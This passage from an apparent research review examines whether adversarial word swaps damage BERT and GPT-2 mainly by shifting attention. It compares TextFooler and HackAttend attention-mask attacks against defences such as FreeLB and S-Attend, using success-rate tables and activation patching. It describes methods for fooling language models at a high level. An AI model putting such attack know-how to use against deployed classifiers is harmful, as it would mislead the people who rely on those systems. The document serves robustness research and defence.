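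The split also depends on the order of the calculation. Combining the old weights with the new values first gives −1.25 for the values and only −0.01 for attention. Li and colleagues appropriately treat shifts in attention as a diagnostic signal, not a complete causal explanation. They use the idea to design a training method that limits changes to the query and key matrices. The method also directly penalizes changes in the meaning of the output, so the main results can't show how much stable attention contributes.

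Wu and colleagues observe that FreeLB and SMART hardly change BERT's attention maps, which suggests that models can be misled while their attention stays much the same. However, they give no figures, and small perturbations of word embeddings are a poor substitute for word swaps, which could disturb attention much more.

The ProTransformer experiments used real word swaps, and the outlying values that Hou and colleagues measured point to changed content as a source of the damage. Their defence doubled BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG's News by discounting such values, without changing the formula for the attention scores. If word swaps worked mainly by redirecting attention among the unchanged words, this defence should have helped much less. But Hou and colleagues measured only distances, so their results don't show how much of the damage comes from values and how much from attention.

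Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, examined attention heads more closely in GPT-2, a text-generating model with 144 heads. They scored each head for four functions:

- Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one.
- Duplicate heads attend to an earlier copy of the current token.
- Induction heads attend to the token that followed the earlier copy, which helps the model continue a repeated sequence.
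- Copying heads make the model more likely to output the token they attend to. This score uses only the matrices that produce the head's values and output, not its queries and keys.

The researchers then replaced 30% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages at random and measured how much each head's attention spread out or narrowed. They also tested how much each head contributed to the damage. For this they used activation patching, in which they ran the model on the altered text but replaced one head's output with its output on the original text. They calculated the recovery as

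$$\frac{\text{loss after patching} - \text{loss on altered text}}{\text{loss on original text} - \text{loss on altered text}} \times 100\%$$

If the loss is 3.9 on the original text, 8.6 on the altered text and 8.1 after patching, the head recovers about 11% of the damage. The table shows the rank correlation of each function with both measurements:

| Head function | Correlation with attention spreading out | Correlation with recovery |
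|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −0.47 | 0.15 |
| Duplicate | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Induction | 0.57 | −0.15 |
| Copying | 0.13 | 0.74 |

Attention spread out most in heads with high induction scores, but restoring those heads did not help more than restoring others. Recovery was highest in heads with high copying scores, where attention did not spread out much more than elsewhere. The correlation between copying and recovery remained at 0.73 after Chan and colleagues accounted for each head's layer and the overall size of its value and output matrices. What a head passes on therefore seems to matter more than how far its attention spreads.

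This suggests that the second claim is wrong, but doesn't prove it. Patching restores a head's entire output, which depends on both its attention weights and its values. The measurement would also miss attention that moves from one word to another without spreading out or narrowing. Chan and colleagues caution that copying heads might be more influential in general.

Random replacement is also very different from a word attack. In a separate test, Chan and colleagues used gradients to choose the most damaging replacements. Replacing at most 5% of the tokens this way raised GPT-2's loss from 3.92 to 5.38. Random replacements at the same positions raised it to 4.81. They did not include these adversarial texts in their analysis of individual heads.

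A more direct test would be to rerun texts that a model misclassified only after a word attack, using the attention weights from the original texts. If the correct labels returned, shifted attention would have been necessary for the errors. Researchers could also run the original texts with the attention weights from the altered ones to see whether shifted attention alone caused errors. Both tests would need word swaps that kept the number of tokens the same.

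### Does protection against one attack carry over to the other?

Liong and colleagues ran HackAttend on BERT models trained in four ways. The table gives the attack success rate, so lower is better:

| Training | ReClor, 1% masks | ReClor, 0.1% masks | DREAM, 1% masks | DREAM, 0.1% masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.9% | 91.2% |
| S-Attend | 100.0% | 87.1% | 97.5% | 85.1% |
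| CreAT | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 90.0% |
| FreeLB | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.9% | 88.3% |

At a masking rate of 1%, nearly every attack still succeeded. At 0.1%, S-Attend lowered the success rate by 12.5 points on ReClor and 6.1 points on DREAM. The model answered about 260 ReClor questions correctly before the attack, so sampling error is about 2 points, too small to explain the drop on ReClor. FreeLB and CreAT gave no protection on ReClor and very little on DREAM.

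Even S-Attend gave only slight protection. If Liong and colleagues used the version trained with half of its attention entries blocked at random, its accuracy on ReClor was about 7% when an attacker chose a tiny fraction of the entries to block. The ordinary model's accuracy under attack was 0.2%. They also write that S-Attend at least increases the number of queries an attack needs, but they don't report those numbers.

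The paper gives two success rates for the ordinary model on ReClor at a masking rate of 0.1%: 99.6% in this comparison and 100.0% elsewhere. The figures of 99.6% and 91.2% match those for the restricted search at 1%, which could visit only 36 attention matrices. Liong and colleagues may have copied the wrong row or mislabeled the masking rate. S-Attend's advantage on ReClor would be about the same if only the ordinary model's figure were wrong, but if the label were wrong for all four models, the masks would have been ten times as large as stated.

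Taken at face value, the results show that a model can resist word attacks without resisting attacks on its attention. FreeLB and S-Attend did about equally well on the questions altered by word attacks, but only S-Attend offered any protection against masks on ReClor. FreeLB prevented nearly all the errors caused by word changes while leaving attention as fragile as before, which would be unlikely if fragile attention were the main cause of those errors. The CreAT results also count against the third claim. CreAT's training perturbations disturb attention more than ordinary adversarial ones do, yet it protected the model against masks no better than FreeLB did.

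However, the word-attack scores come from fixed test sets, apparently made to fool the ordinary model, so FreeLB may have given no real protection against word changes on ReClor. FreeLB did improve accuracy under fresh attacks on AG's News and IMDB, which makes it more plausible that fragile attention and fragility to word changes are separate, but nobody ran HackAttend on those models.

Liong and colleagues' idea also depends more on one direction of the third claim than on the other. If fragile attention is an important cause of errors from word changes, making attention more robust should reduce those errors. Fragile attention could still be one cause even if FreeLB protects against word changes through something other than attention, such as a less sensitive output layer. S-Attend is the only defence in the table that clearly made attention more robust to masks, and its resistance to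 word changes has been measured only on the fixed texts.

Running both TextFooler and HackAttend from scratch on each defended model would test the third claim properly. SST-2 would suit this test better than ReClor, where HackAttend succeeds so often that most differences between models disappear.
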